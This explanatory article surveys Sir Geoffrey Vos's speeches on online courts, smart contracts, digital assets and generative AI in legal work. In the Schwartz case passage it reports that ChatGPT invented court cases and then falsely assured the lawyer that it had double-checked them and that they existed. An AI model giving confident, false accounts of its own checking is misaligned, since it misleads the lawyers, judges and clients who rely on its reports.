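# Sir Geoffrey Vos's speeches on AI and the law, 2021 to 2025

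## The office, the speaker and the main speeches by date

Sir Geoffrey Vos was Master of the Rolls, the judge at the head of civil justice in England and Wales, from 11 January 2021 to 31 October 2026. Civil justice covers disputes over matters such as debts, contracts, property and injuries, but not criminal trials. Throughout his term, Vos gave speeches to lawyers, judges, bankers and academics in which he argued that the law and the courts had to adopt new technology. Until 2022 he spoke mostly about moving disputes online and about contracts that run as computer code. After ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, he spoke increasingly about artificial intelligence, at first as a tool for lawyers and later as something that might make judicial decisions.

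### The office and its holder

The title Master of the Rolls comes from the parchment rolls on which clerks wrote charters, patents and important judgments. The holder once looked after these rolls, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls*. The post goes back to at least the 13th century, and its holder still chairs the council that advises on national records. The job is now mostly judging. The Master of the Rolls presides over the civil side of the Court of Appeal, decides how to deploy its judges, and usually sits with two of them on the most complex cases. The court is one step below the Supreme Court. Only the Lady Chief Justice ranks higher than the Master of the Rolls among the judges of England and Wales.

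The Master of the Rolls has also been Head of Civil Justice since 2002, and this newer role matters more for the speeches. As Head of Civil Justice, Vos chaired three committees. The Civil Justice Council advises on the civil justice system as a whole, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee writes the rules that the civil courts follow. Parliament created the third, the Online Procedure Rule Committee, through the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 to set rules and standards for resolving disputes online.

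Vos had planned to study natural sciences at Cambridge, but while teaching in Nairobi before university he wrote to his college asking to change subject, and picked law from a booklet. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Appointment of the Master of the Rolls*, he became a barrister in 1977 and Queen's Counsel (a senior barrister) in 1993, chaired the Bar Council in 2007, and became a High Court judge in October 2009 and a Court of Appeal judge in 2013. On 24 October 2016 he became Chancellor of the High Court, the judge in charge of its business and property work. While Chancellor, he also began chairing the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group within the government-backed LawtechUK that issues statements on how English law treats new technology.

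Vos was interested in technology before he took office, and was already making one of his main arguments for it. In November 2020, while still Chancellor, he told an audience at the launch of a report on legal services that the courts were economic infrastructure, much like ports. If ships could no longer use a port built in 1745, he said, the country would deepen it or build another.

Vos disliked being labelled a technology enthusiast. "People mistake my passion as being all about technology," he told Anthony Inglese in an interview for *Counsel*, the barristers' magazine. He said his aim was access to justice, which he thought nobody could deliver without digitisation. Many of the speeches are about what happens to a person with a small claim and no lawyer, and they present software as the remedy.

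On 12 January 2026 Vos announced that he would retire at the end of October. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls announces forthcoming retirement from the judiciary* (2026), the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, recalled that he had talked about blockchain, AI and cryptocurrencies well before the words were common. Sir Colin Birss, who had been Chancellor of the High Court and, before that, deputy head of civil justice, succeeded him on 1 November 2026. Scottish Legal News reported in *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI* that Birss had also been the lead judge for AI since 2023. He was due to give the lecture, on AI and legal reasoning, on 20 November.

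### The standing of a judge's speech

A speech by the Master of the Rolls is not a source of English law, which comes from statutes and decided cases. A Court of Appeal judgment binds lower courts on the points of law the judges had to settle to reach their decision, usually after hearing both sides. A speech is given without opposing argument, and any judge who later hears a case on the same point, including Vos, is free to ignore it.

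By convention, judges also avoid party politics and the merits of individual cases in their speeches, and a judge who commits too strongly to a view may have to stand aside when the question reaches court. In *Timmins v Gormley*, the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial of an injury claim because the part-time judge who heard it had published intemperate articles that favoured claimants against insurers. This limits what readers can infer from the speeches. When Vos asked whether a lawyer might be negligent for using AI, or for failing to use it, he could explain the problem, but he could hardly promise how his own court would rule.

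The speeches carried weight because of the posts Vos held. A plan he floated at a conference could later come before a committee he chaired, and practitioners read his speeches with that in mind. *Seven speeches*, an article by Tony Guise for the *Solicitors Journal*, used seven speeches from Vos's first year in office to plot where the civil, family and tribunal courts were likely to go from 2022. Guise had a commercial interest in Vos's plans, since he ran a company that offers an online platform for disputes. He did, though, identify money as a gap. The government had just announced a further £200 million for court modernisation, on top of £1.4 billion already spent, and the new sum had to come out of the budgets of five other departments. A head of civil justice can design a system and write some of its rules, but ministers have to pay for it and Parliament has to legislate for any new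 powers it needs.

### Basic terms

The terms "blockchain" and "on-chain" recur throughout the speeches. A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a record shared among many computers and designed so that nobody can alter past entries. The computers group new entries into blocks, and each block includes a short code calculated from the contents of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, the code for its block no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other computers reject the altered copy. Anything recorded on a blockchain is "on-chain".

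A cryptoasset is a digital token, such as Bitcoin, whose ownership is recorded on a distributed ledger. The holder controls it with a secret key, a long number that authorises transfers. There is no object to hold and, with a token like Bitcoin, no bank or debtor to sue, so lawyers wondered for years whether English law could treat cryptoassets as property.

A smart contract is an agreement in which computer code automatically carries out some or all of the terms. In a crop insurance contract, for example, the insurer might agree to pay a fixed sum if less than a certain amount of rain falls in June. The code reads the rainfall figure from a weather service and, if it is low enough, transfers the money without anyone making a claim. Legal problems can arise because the code will pay out even if the weather data are false or one side tricked the other into the deal.

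Generative AI programs such as ChatGPT produce text or images in answer to a request. They write text a piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation based on patterns in the enormous body of text on which developers trained them. A likely continuation may be false, and a false statement that the program presents as fact is called a hallucination. The hallucinations that alarmed lawyers most were invented court cases with plausible names and references.

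### The speeches by date

The judiciary's website lists speeches by the day they were posted, not the day they were given. Its list for 2023 and early 2024, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls*, puts the Bar Council lecture under 18 July 2023, although Vos gave it in June. It puts the Manchester speech under 11 March 2024, but the text, Vos's *AI – Transforming the work of lawyers and judges* (2024), is dated Friday 8 March, 3.05 pm. Vos illustrated that speech with AI-generated images.

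On 22 May 2024, Vos gave the annual address in memory of Lord Taylor of Gosforth, a former Lord Chief Justice, to barristers who specialise in professional negligence. He called it *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* (2024). On 9 October he spoke in Dublin on European data protection law in *AI and the GDPR* (2024). The official text calls the event an Irish Law Society industry event, while the Law Society of Ireland's *Don't impede innovation with premature regs* describes the same event as a European Law Institute seminar at Blackhall Place, the society's headquarters. A week later Vos gave *The Digital Trading Revolution* (2024) at Legal Geek, a large legal technology conference in east London, where he introduced himself as the 98th Master of the Rolls.

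Vos gave the Blackstone lecture, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024), at Oxford on 27 November. It was the last of a series. In his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), given at Durham the next spring, he traced the thinking behind the lecture to a run of engagements that had begun in Lausanne.

Vos spoke at two LawtechUK events in early 2025. In his *Speech by the Master of the Rolls at the LawtechUK Generative AI* event (2025), on 5 February, he mentioned that he had spoken the week before at the launch of a report on AI by JUSTICE, the law reform charity. He gave the conference keynote on 12 March, according to the Inner Temple Library's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference* (2025). He returned to Legal Geek on 15 October with *What a difference a year makes* (2025).

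The table leaves out most of what Vos said about costs, diversity and the general business of the courts. Where no separate title appears, the third column gives the occasion.

| Date | Host or venue | Title or occasion | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2021 | Law Society of England and Wales, webinar | *Reliable data and technology: the direction of travel for civil justice* | Data and online courts |
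| 10 March 2021 | International Swaps and Derivatives Association, online forum | *Technological challenges for English law and jurisdiction* | English law and new technology |
| 26 March 2021 | University of Hull | *The Relationship between Formal and Informal Justice* | Courts and out-of-court settlement |
| 10 May 2021 | London International Disputes Week | Keynote speech | Accredited pre-court portals |
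| 17 June 2021 | London School of Economics | *Recovery or radical transformation* | Effect of covid-19 on the courts |
| 28 October 2021 | GEMME (European judges for mediation), Dublin | *Mediated interventions within the Court Dispute Resolution Process* | Mediation inside the court process |
| 4 November 2021 | JUSTICE | Tom Sargant memorial lecture | Civil justice reform |
| 24 February 2022 | LawtechUK | Launch of the *Smarter Contracts* report | Smart contracts |
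| 17 March 2022 | Society for Computers and Law | Lecture | Future of dispute resolution |
| 7 April 2022 | Socio-Legal Studies Association, York | Conference speech | Digital justice |
| 8 June 2022 | Chartered Institute of Arbitrators | Roebuck lecture | Mediation and online justice |
| 25 July 2022 | Bank of England | Symposium speech | English law and digital assets |
| 19 April 2023 | Lincoln's Inn, London | McNair lecture: *The future of London as a pre-eminent dispute resolution centre* | London's legal market |
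| 14 June 2023 | Law Society of Scotland | Conference speech | AI and legal work |
| June 2023 | Bar Council | Law Reform Lecture | AI and modernised courts |
| 2 November 2023 | Technology and Construction Court, 150th anniversary | *Justice in the Digital Age* | Digital justice |
| 8 March 2024 | Manchester Law Society | *AI – Transforming the work of lawyers and judges* | AI for lawyers and judges |
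| 14 May 2024 | University College London | Speech | AI and the law |
| 22 May 2024 | Professional Negligence Bar Association, Lincoln's Inn | *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* | Lawyers' liability and AI |
| 9 October 2024 | Law Society of Ireland, Dublin | *AI and the GDPR* | Regulation of automated decisions |
| 16 October 2024 | Legal Geek, London | *The Digital Trading Revolution: Underpinned by Law* | Digital trade |
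| 27 November 2024 | Pembroke College, Oxford | Blackstone lecture: *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* | Human rights and machines |
| 5 February 2025 | LawtechUK, London | Generative AI event | Generative AI in the legal system |
| 12 March 2025 | LawtechUK | Conference keynote | AI in the legal profession |
| 1 May 2025 (posted) | International Forum on Online Dispute Resolution, Greenwich | *The Digital Justice System – an engine for resolving disputes* | Online justice |
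| 15 May 2025 | Durham University | Keynote, conference on human rights and AI policy | Human rights and machine-made decisions |
| 15 October 2025 | Legal Geek, London | *What a difference a year makes* | Lawyers' take-up of AI |

The judiciary's notice of Vos's Bar Council lecture of June 2023 already put the role of AI in the law first, but the term did not appear in the title of one of his speeches until March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT. It appears in three of that year's six titles, with "machine" in a fourth. Vos also continued to speak on older subjects, including digital trade in October 2024 and, in May 2025, the digital justice system, his plan to link legal help, pre-court portals and courts online. In November 2025, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Geoffrey Vos*, he spoke at Queen Mary University of London about the International Jurisdiction Taskforce,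 a cross-border counterpart to the UKJT.

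## Online justice, smart contracts and digital assets

Vos devoted most of his technology speeches in 2021 and 2022 to two programmes. The first was the digital justice system, in which people would take a dispute online from the first complaint to, if necessary, a judge's decision. The second was his work through the UKJT to give smart contracts and cryptoassets a secure place in English law. He connected the two because he expected people to trade through automatic digital records and to want their disputes settled almost as fast as they traded.

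### A small claim in the funnel

In *How Judges Work* (2021), a speech to JUSTICE, Vos described online justice as a funnel with three layers. An example from his Hull speech, *The Relationship between Formal and Informal Justice* (2021), illustrates how it would work. A customer claims £1,000 from a seller for failing to deliver 50 fencing panels. The seller replies that 25 did arrive.

The customer would begin at a public website or app for all kinds of disputes. The site would only direct the customer to a suitable portal, without judging the claim.

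The second layer would consist of portals where the two sides would try to settle before going to court. Industry bodies, ombudsmen (complaints services for sectors such as energy and banking) and the government already ran many of them. In his keynote at *London International Disputes Week 2021* (2021), Vos proposed accrediting portals with a kind of "blue tick". Operators would have to run a fair process, build in attempts at settlement, and record each case as a single set of data in a standard format, so that the customer would enter the price and the number of missing panels only once.

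If the parties did not settle, the portal would send that data straight to the third layer, the online court. There, a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer, would replace most of the written pleadings and narrow the dispute to whether 25 panels had arrived. In Vos's example, software in the court system would then suggest a payment of £500. If either side refused, a judge could decide from the uploaded evidence, often without a hearing.

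In May 2021 Vos gave figures for how many disputes people already took to these services, and how few reached the senior courts:

| Service or court | Volume |
|---|---|
| Money Claims Online (mainly utilities and finance companies) | 1.3 million |
| Personal injury portal | 690,000 a year |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | 300,000 a year |
| Online Civil Money Claims (people without lawyers) | 200,000 so far |
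| Possession Claims Online | 100,000 a year |
| Energy ombudsman | 57,000 a year |
| Communications ombudsman | 20,000 a year |
| Business and Property Courts | under 20,000 a year |
| Housing Ombudsman | 15,000 a year |
| Court of Appeal, civil side | under 1,000 appeals a year |

He thought lawyers paid far too much attention to judges' decisions, given how few disputes ended in one, and that this small minority of cases should not dictate how the whole system worked.

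The 1.3 million money claims, the largest group in the table, are the least like the fencing claim. Utilities and finance companies brought most of them, so the individuals involved were mostly defendants. Vos had pointed out in Hull that the system for these claims had no settlement stage, and that many people ended up with county court judgments against them. He wanted defendants to be able to agree payment plans first. Without a settlement stage, a faster system would mostly help companies get judgments sooner.

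### Phones, paper and people without access

Vos often argued that young people, who expect to get everything instantly on their phones, would not go on accepting a court system of paper, distant buildings and long waits. He also told JUSTICE that a paper court had fitted the rest of people's lives when he began studying law in 1973, because they banked, shopped and wrote letters on paper too, but that by 2021 it no longer did. Video hearings and PDF files did not solve the problem, because they left the old timetable in place. A defendant still had 14 days to acknowledge a claim and another 14 to file a defence, and a small claim could take six months or a year. The new online money claims service had settled some cases in hours or days.

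The delays are good evidence for changing the procedure, but shopping habits are weaker evidence of how people want to settle disputes. Vos had himself given contrary evidence in Hull, where he said that people who have paid a court fee for a small claim often feel entitled to a judge's ruling and opt out of mediation. Some settlement projects had stalled because too few people took part.

Nic Madge raised a more basic objection in *A radical vision*, soon after Vos took office. He agreed that civil justice needed fundamental reform and better IT, but asked what would happen to people who could not use it. About 96 per cent of households had internet access, but only 84 per cent of the population could get online with a smartphone, and only 53 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Madge worried even more about people who struggle with reading, with English or with their mental health. He wrote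 that some small claims look hopeless on paper but become compelling once the person explains them aloud. He feared that whatever remained of the old system would become second-class justice for people who could not enter the funnel.

Vos accepted that the system had to protect digitally disadvantaged people, but in May 2021 he said that this "should not hold us back". In *The Future for Dispute Resolution* (March 2022), he said that any system must cater effectively for this group, but that the majority who could use digital services also had a claim to access to justice. In May 2024 he conceded that some, "if not many", of the people with disputes lacked online access or the confidence to use it. The help he offered them was early legal advice, which was also online.

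Parliament gave a firmer answer in section 19(6) of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. If the online rules require people to bring or conduct a case electronically, they must also let anyone without a lawyer choose a non-electronic route. This answers the objection about access to a computer, but it does less for people who need to explain their case aloud, since a paper form is no easier for someone who struggles to write.

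### How much of the system existed by 2026

In a March 2022 lecture, Vos forecast that England and Wales would have a "truly integrated" online system for civil, family and tribunal disputes by the mid-2020s at the latest, and that paper would be obsolete. For the purposes of the lecture, he assumed the system would be running by about 2024.

By May 2024 he had stopped using the word "funnel" because, as he explained in *The Future of Courts* (2024), research had shown that people take more complicated routes through a dispute. The new plan was to connect existing services so that they could pass people and data to one another and to the courts. The Online Procedure Rule Committee would set common data standards for them, much as open banking does for banks. The plan had also become cheaper. In his foreword to the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model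 for the Digital Justice System* (2025), Vos wrote that the system was "not a new costly digital infrastructure".

The plan for a blue tick was also scaled back. In 2021 Vos saw no reason why the government could not regulate the portals. In July 2025 the committee acknowledged that it could not currently enforce its standards against private providers, although it might later make compliance a condition of connecting to the courts' systems. A year later, the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Statement on future priorities and next steps* (2026) promised a voluntary, non-binding code of practice, which the committee had not yet published. The statement did not list the single public website among its priorities.

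The court layer made the most progress. By March 2022 people had made almost 300,000 claims through Online Civil Money Claims, and a separate service for damages claims was growing. But the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *OPRC June 2025 meeting minutes* (2025) record that the money claims service was still formally a pilot, which the civil rule committee had extended to October 2026.

The committee's core rules came into force on 7 September 2026, and the first pilots began on 29 September, a month before Vos retired. Hilborne (2026) reported in *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* that they covered possession claims, in which a landlord asks the court for a property back, at Bradford, Huddersfield and Wandsworth county courts. A fourth pilot, at Caernarfon, was to follow on 15 October. Only social landlords could use the service, which took them through about 30 screens.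 Solicitors had to keep using the older online system or a claim form, while people without lawyers could fill in paper forms for the court to upload.

The forecast was wrong about both integration and paper. The courts had several working online services but no single joined-up system. The first claimants to use the new rules were landlords, rather than the customer with a small claim and no lawyer.

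A lack of money explains part of the delay. Madge had warned in 2021 that the new systems would be expensive and might cost more to develop than the existing ones cost to maintain. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *OPRC November 2025 minutes* (2025) record that the committee paused its work on pre-court services until the new year because it lacked resources, but in January 2026 members learned that there was funding to digitise the property tribunal. The Law Society's president, Mark Evans, welcomed the September pilots but told Hilborne's publication that technology was no substitute for investment, above all in legal aid.

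### Putting digital assets on a legal footing

English law has traditionally sorted personal property into "things in possession", which are objects such as cars, and "things in action", which are rights, such as debts, that the owner can enforce only by suing. A Bitcoin is neither, so there was doubt about whether it could be property. Vos recalled in *The International Jurisdiction Taskforce* (2025) that he had identified this uncertainty in 2018 and called for urgent action in a lecture at Liverpool in May 2019.

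That November the UKJT published its Legal Statement, which concluded that cryptoassets could be property and that smart contracts could be binding contracts. Vos reported in *Technological challenges for English law and jurisdiction* (2021) that by March 2021 courts in England and Wales, Singapore and New Zealand had quoted it with approval. Like his speeches, the statement had no legal force of its own and mattered because judges chose to follow it.

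The UKJT published its Digital Dispute Resolution Rules on 22 April 2021. The parties to a smart contract can agree in advance to use them. If a dispute arises, an arbitrator or an expert decides it under English law within a very short period, and the parties can stay anonymous to each other. The arbitrator can also use the private key, the secret code that controls the assets, to enforce the decision on the blockchain. If a false rainfall figure triggered the crop insurance payment, for example, the arbitrator might send the money back without asking the farmer for it. But the rules bind only people who have agreed to them, so they are little use against a thief.

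It is hard to tell how many people used them. Vos said in March 2022 that small technology businesses were starting to adopt them and in March 2025 that they had been "widely adopted", but he gave no numbers either time. In November 2025 he said he suspected they would need amending.

The rules dealt with the last of four obstacles to smart contracts that Vos had listed in May 2021. The others were doubt about the legal status of cryptoassets, the lack of central bank digital currencies (official digital money that a smart contract could pay out automatically), and the lack of an accepted way to digitise commercial documents. He said all four were on the way to being overcome.

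Parliament has since dealt with two of them. A bill of lading is a shipping document whose holder can claim the cargo. An ordinary computer file cannot do this, because a dishonest seller could send identical copies to two buyers. Under the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, an electronic version has the same effect as paper if a reliable system distinguishes it from copies, protects it from alteration, allows only one person at a time to control it, lets that person prove control, and ends that control when the document is transferred. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has a single operative sentence, under which something can be property even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. Vos celebrated it in *Property (digital assets)* (2026) as one of the shortest Acts ever. The Act leaves judges to decide which digital things qualify and what rights their owners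 have.

Central bank digital currencies did not arrive on schedule. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a ban on developing them in the United States, and by that November Vos expected digital trade to grow through dollar stablecoins, which are privately issued tokens backed by reserves. He also said that international finance, transport and trade were still resisting full digitisation. The UKJT and Parliament had already removed much of the legal doubt, so this resistance suggests that, contrary to the original diagnosis, the law had never been the main obstacle.

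### "Unstoppable" blockchain and the end of factual disputes

Vos made his boldest forecast in *Contracts, just smarter*, a speech at the launch of a UKJT report on smart contracts in February 2022. He said that blockchain stood where the internet had stood in about 1995, and was just as "unstoppable". He pointed to existing uses such as automated house purchases, instant insurance payments and household energy networks. These showed that the technology worked, but not that it would spread everywhere. By comparing blockchain with the internet, which was already known to have succeeded, he also assumed the outcome he was predicting. Three weeks later he repeated the comparison, this time adding the words "I am told".

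Vos argued that if an unalterable ledger recorded most of what people and companies did, there would be little left to argue about in court. After a car crash, the cars' own records would show their speeds, so no one would need to measure skid marks. He said that by 2040 factual disputes "as we know them" would almost disappear from most civil claims. Injury cases would mostly be about how to interpret undisputed evidence and how much compensation to pay.

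The weak point is the inference that a record is true because it cannot be altered. A ledger proves that someone, or some device, made an entry at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose the fencing seller's driver scans 50 labels but unloads 25 panels. The blockchain will permanently show 50 deliveries, and the customer will still need a judge to hear evidence about how many panels were unloaded. Someone who steals a private key can make a transfer that looks exactly like one by the owner, and a fraudster can trick the owner into making one. The record also will not include what the parties promised each other on the phone.

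Vos partly allowed for this. He did not expect fraud to disappear within a generation, and he noted that litigation over crypto-fraud had already increased massively and would keep growing. That growth undermines his forecast more than he admitted, because blockchains already record ownership of cryptoassets. If unalterable records ended factual disputes, disputes over crypto should have been among the first to decline. It is plausible that better records will settle some questions about times, speeds and payments, though an ordinary database could often do the same.

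Vos revised his timetable in his April 2023 McNair lecture, *The future of London as a pre-eminent dispute resolution centre*. He said that outside Bitcoin and decentralised finance, adoption of blockchain "has not yet gone at the speed predicted", and that "perhaps we were wrong" to think that new trading methods would change everything overnight. He described bankers, insurers and shippers as conservative, and said an Australian lawyer had told him that they liked to change one thing at a time. He still thought digitisation "probably inevitable", which is clearly weaker than "unstoppable", but he expected generative AI to have an effect quickly.

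In his keynote to the LawtechUK conference in March 2025, Vos recalled "spouting the prediction" in early speeches that there would be more than 3 trillion smart contracts a year within five years, and said such predictions needed frequent review.

### English law and harm caused by AI

Throughout, Vos maintained that English law "can and will adapt" to new technology, as he told the derivatives industry in March 2021. He had a commercial reason for wanting companies around the world to choose it for their digital contracts. In 2022 he said that English law governed €600 trillion of privately negotiated derivatives trading a year, as well as large markets in metals, mergers and insurance.

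The record since then partly supports him. Judges accepted cryptoassets as property before Parliament acted, but electronic trade documents needed a statute. Britain was the first G7 country to pass one, though Bahrain, Singapore and Abu Dhabi had legislated earlier. Vos admitted in the McNair lecture that some businesses had begun to choose French or German law because those countries had passed laws on digital trade.

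The UKJT published further statements on digital shares and bonds in February 2023 and on insolvency in April 2024. In March 2026 it launched a report on what it means to control a digital asset. The International Jurisdiction Taskforce, formed in July 2025, began comparing the law in different countries because blockchains operate across borders, while courts' authority is mostly national. Its first paper, in February 2026, covered seven jurisdictions.

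In 2025 the UKJT also turned to AI. Vos gave several reasons, including similar projects in the EU and the United States, and uncertainty among businesses about who would pay when AI caused harm. The taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. It concluded that English law could largely cope without a special liability regime, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reported that, under the statement, a business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because its chatbot produced it, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not have foreseen. A public consultation left the taskforce's position largely unchanged, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*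 (2026).

The conclusion is unsurprising. Vos had said the previous November that the statement might well find English law able to deal with the issues, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says its legal statements seek to demonstrate the common law's ability to respond to new technology. The analysis isn't wrong for that reason, but the Taskforce is not a neutral judge of whether English law is good enough, because its task is to promote that law.

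Proof will probably be the main issue in the hardest cases. Under ordinary English rules, someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Vos acknowledged in March 2021 that people may be unable to understand or explain what an algorithm produces. The EU proposed to help claimants by having courts presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had led to the harmful AI output unless the defendant could show otherwise, but it later withdrew the plan.

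## Generative AI in the work of lawyers

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. In the McNair lecture on 19 April, Vos said that it was likely to transform lawyers' work and perhaps, a little later, the business of judging. Over the next three years he developed the argument that lawyers had no real choice about using such tools. Listeners kept responding with the same example, a lawyer who had cited court cases that ChatGPT made up.

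### GPT-4 and the bar exam

To show how fast AI was improving, Vos pointed to the American bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 per cent and its successor, GPT-4, in the top 10 per cent. He thought this perhaps showed a real possibility that AI would become more intelligent and capable than humans.

His figures match OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives GPT-3.5 a score of 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 a score of 298. But a candidate's rank depends on who else sat the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that 298 comes close to the top 10 per cent on figures from a February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates are people who failed the previous July. Among July candidates, the same score beats about 68 per cent, and among people taking the exam for the first time about 62 per cent. Among those who passed, GPT-4 was roughly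 in the middle overall, but on the essays it beat only about 15 per cent. The researchers who ran the original test reject the lower estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

Vos's point about speed still holds, since even Martínez calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap. The exam result was weaker evidence of how well GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. GPT-4 did worst on the essays, which are closer to legal work than multiple-choice questions are, and the exam does not test the law of any particular state.

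In the same lecture, Vos expected generative AI to have an effect much sooner than blockchain because it was already available to anyone. This makes sense because a solicitor can ask ChatGPT for a draft contract without anyone else's agreement, while an electronic shipping document is little use unless the buyer, the bank and the carrier all accept it.

### A pause, alignment and the Schwartz case

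Vos also listed three debates that he did not intend to enter that evening: whether AI was developing too fast and in a direction that endangered mankind, whether more effort should go into aligning it with human values, and whether governments should control research into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He entered them eight weeks later, on 14 June, in his *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2023) to the Law Society of Scotland.

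Vos discussed control of research in three sentences. He doubted that countries would ever cooperate well enough for a pause in research to be effective. He hoped for regulation instead, though he expected it to lag behind the technology. He did not say whether a pause would be a good idea.

Vos said less about the danger to mankind, and later treated it mostly as a matter of misuse. In *Justice in the Digital Age*, given on 2 November 2023 during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he called the ethical questions important but said that safety concerns should not stop the courts from adopting valuable technology. In Manchester the following March, he said there was "nothing scary about AI" itself, only about the few ill-intentioned people who might use it, and compared it with cars, aeroplanes and oil. This leaves out the main worry in the alignment debate, that a system may cause harm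 none of its users wanted.

Vos's example of poor alignment was the case of Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer he had read about in the *Times*. Schwartz's client was suing because a metal trolley had hit his leg on a flight, and Schwartz used ChatGPT to prepare his submissions. They relied on six cases that Judge Kevin Castel described as "bogus decisions with bogus quotes and bogus citations". One was Varghese v China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 appeal, whose reference number belonged to an extradition case. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, what its source was, and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that it had double-checked and Varghese did exist, and that the others were in "reputable legal databases".

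Vos thought ChatGPT's answer was partly true, because the reference number was real, but that it had misunderstood what Schwartz was asking. He wanted programmers to explain to their AIs what people mean by "is this a real case". He also thought Schwartz might have got a more accurate answer by asking whether Varghese appeared under that reference and decided that particular point. Later that month, in his *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the Bar Council* (2023), he concluded that lawyers need to ask "much more granular questions".

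The way ChatGPT generates text is a better explanation. In a legal argument about an injured passenger, it is likely to produce a case with a surname, an airline, a court and a number in the right format, whether or not the case exists. Schwartz's question was clear enough, and the true answer was no, but ChatGPT generated its answers to his follow-up questions in the same way, so they were not an independent check.

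Schwartz's case also gives some evidence that asking a chatbot for more detail can produce more detailed inventions. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, an English judgment on false citations, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) recounts that the New York court ordered the lawyer to produce the missing cases. He asked ChatGPT to summarise them and handed in the results, whose legal analysis Judge Castel called "gibberish". Sharp also doubted that telling a chatbot not to answer when it is unsure would materially reduce the risk.

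The Law Society of Scotland's *ChatGPT and the future of law*, a critical reply to the speech, gives the same explanation based on word prediction. It also objects to the idea that programmers can explain human meaning to an AI, because nobody explicitly programs how a language model behaves. Developers have people rank sample answers, train a second model on the rankings, and use that model to adjust the language model. The reply questions whether the people ranking the answers know any law, and whether anyone can use a dataset to infer the principles on which courts work.

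Vos was still right that this was an alignment problem in the broad sense, because the system gives plausible answers when users want true ones. He also suggested a more promising remedy to the Bar Council, which was to give an AI access to case-law databases and legal textbooks but not to most of the internet. That should reduce invented cases, though a system can still cite a real case for a point that the case did not decide. By March 2024 Vos was giving the word-prediction explanation himself.

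### Why Vos thought lawyers had "no real choice"

Vos told the Bar Council that lawyers have a duty to the public to make constructive use of any technology that helps them give a better, quicker and more cost-effective service. He said they must also protect people from its harmful effects, but he did not think the risks justified abandoning it. Later in the lecture, he predicted that lawyers were "not going to get away without using AI".

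Vos's prediction about lawyers' use of AI depends mainly on what clients will pay for. He had said in the McNair lecture that businesses would not want to pay for things they could get free. In Manchester he concluded that using AI was "unlikely to be optional", because clients would not pay for a contract drafted from scratch if AI could produce a serviceable one for a lawyer to check. Nor would they pay lawyers to read thousands of pages that AI could summarise in seconds.

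In his May 2024 lecture on professional negligence, Vos accepted that this principle had limits. He said people do not trust every machine, citing a survey in which more than two-thirds said they would feel unsafe in a driverless car. He also expected that parents would still want human lawyers when a court might take their children into care. But he could not see clients paying "armies" of paralegals and junior solicitors to check documents for a stock market flotation if a machine could do it for nothing.

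The weakness in the argument is that AI's work isn't free, because someone has to check it. Vos had told the Bar Council that checking an AI's submissions might sometimes take longer than writing them. The client is therefore comparing a lawyer's draft with an AI draft plus the hours spent checking it. AI is probably the better choice for a standard contract, where an experienced lawyer can see most of the faults just by reading the draft. It may not be for a legal argument that cites 45 cases, because someone has to look up all 45. According to the Expert Witness Institute, Vos also told experts at a conference in June 2026 that a model is more likely to miss the point the more material it is given. If so, AI summaries of very long documents are less useful too.

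Vos made his fullest argument for adopting AI in his *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) at LawtechUK's February event, where he said there was "no real choice about whether lawyers and judges embrace AI". He gave three reasons: every industry that lawyers serve will be using AI, many future disputes will be about its use or non-use, and it will save time and money.

Saving time and money is the only strong reason for lawyers to use AI in their own work. The other two reasons show that lawyers need to understand it. A lawyer who sues surgeons has to know how an operation should go, but does not have to perform one. Trying the tools is probably a good way to learn their faults, but a lawyer could do that without using them for clients.

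Courts can also set some limits on the use of AI. The Supreme Court of New South Wales had just banned the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, and required experts to get permission before using it to draft reports. Vos doubted that anyone could "turn back the tide", since people in many places were already using AI for these purposes. Widespread use makes a ban harder to enforce, but it does not show that the ban is wrong. A witness statement should be the witness's own account, and a chatbot used to improve the wording can easily change the account itself.

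Vos became more insistent that lawyers should use AI. In February 2025 he wanted them to embrace it "cautiously and responsibly". His *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), given in Sydney in August 2026, started from the position that they had no choice but to embrace it "wholeheartedly", though he still insisted on careful checking. The Chief Justice of New South Wales, Andrew Bell, whose approach was "relatively conservative", had raised concerns about bias, confidentiality, false information and chatbots confidently changing their answers when challenged. Vos thought he and Bell agreed more than they disagreed.

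At Legal Geek in October 2025, Vos said that lawyers had been "generally in denial" about AI a year earlier and were now "piling into" ChatGPT, Claude and specialist legal products such as Harvey and Legora. In 2026 he said that clients were asking law firms to confirm what AI had already told them, and expected to pay less for it. He gave no figures, but this is what one would expect from his argument about money.

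### Liability for using AI and for not using it

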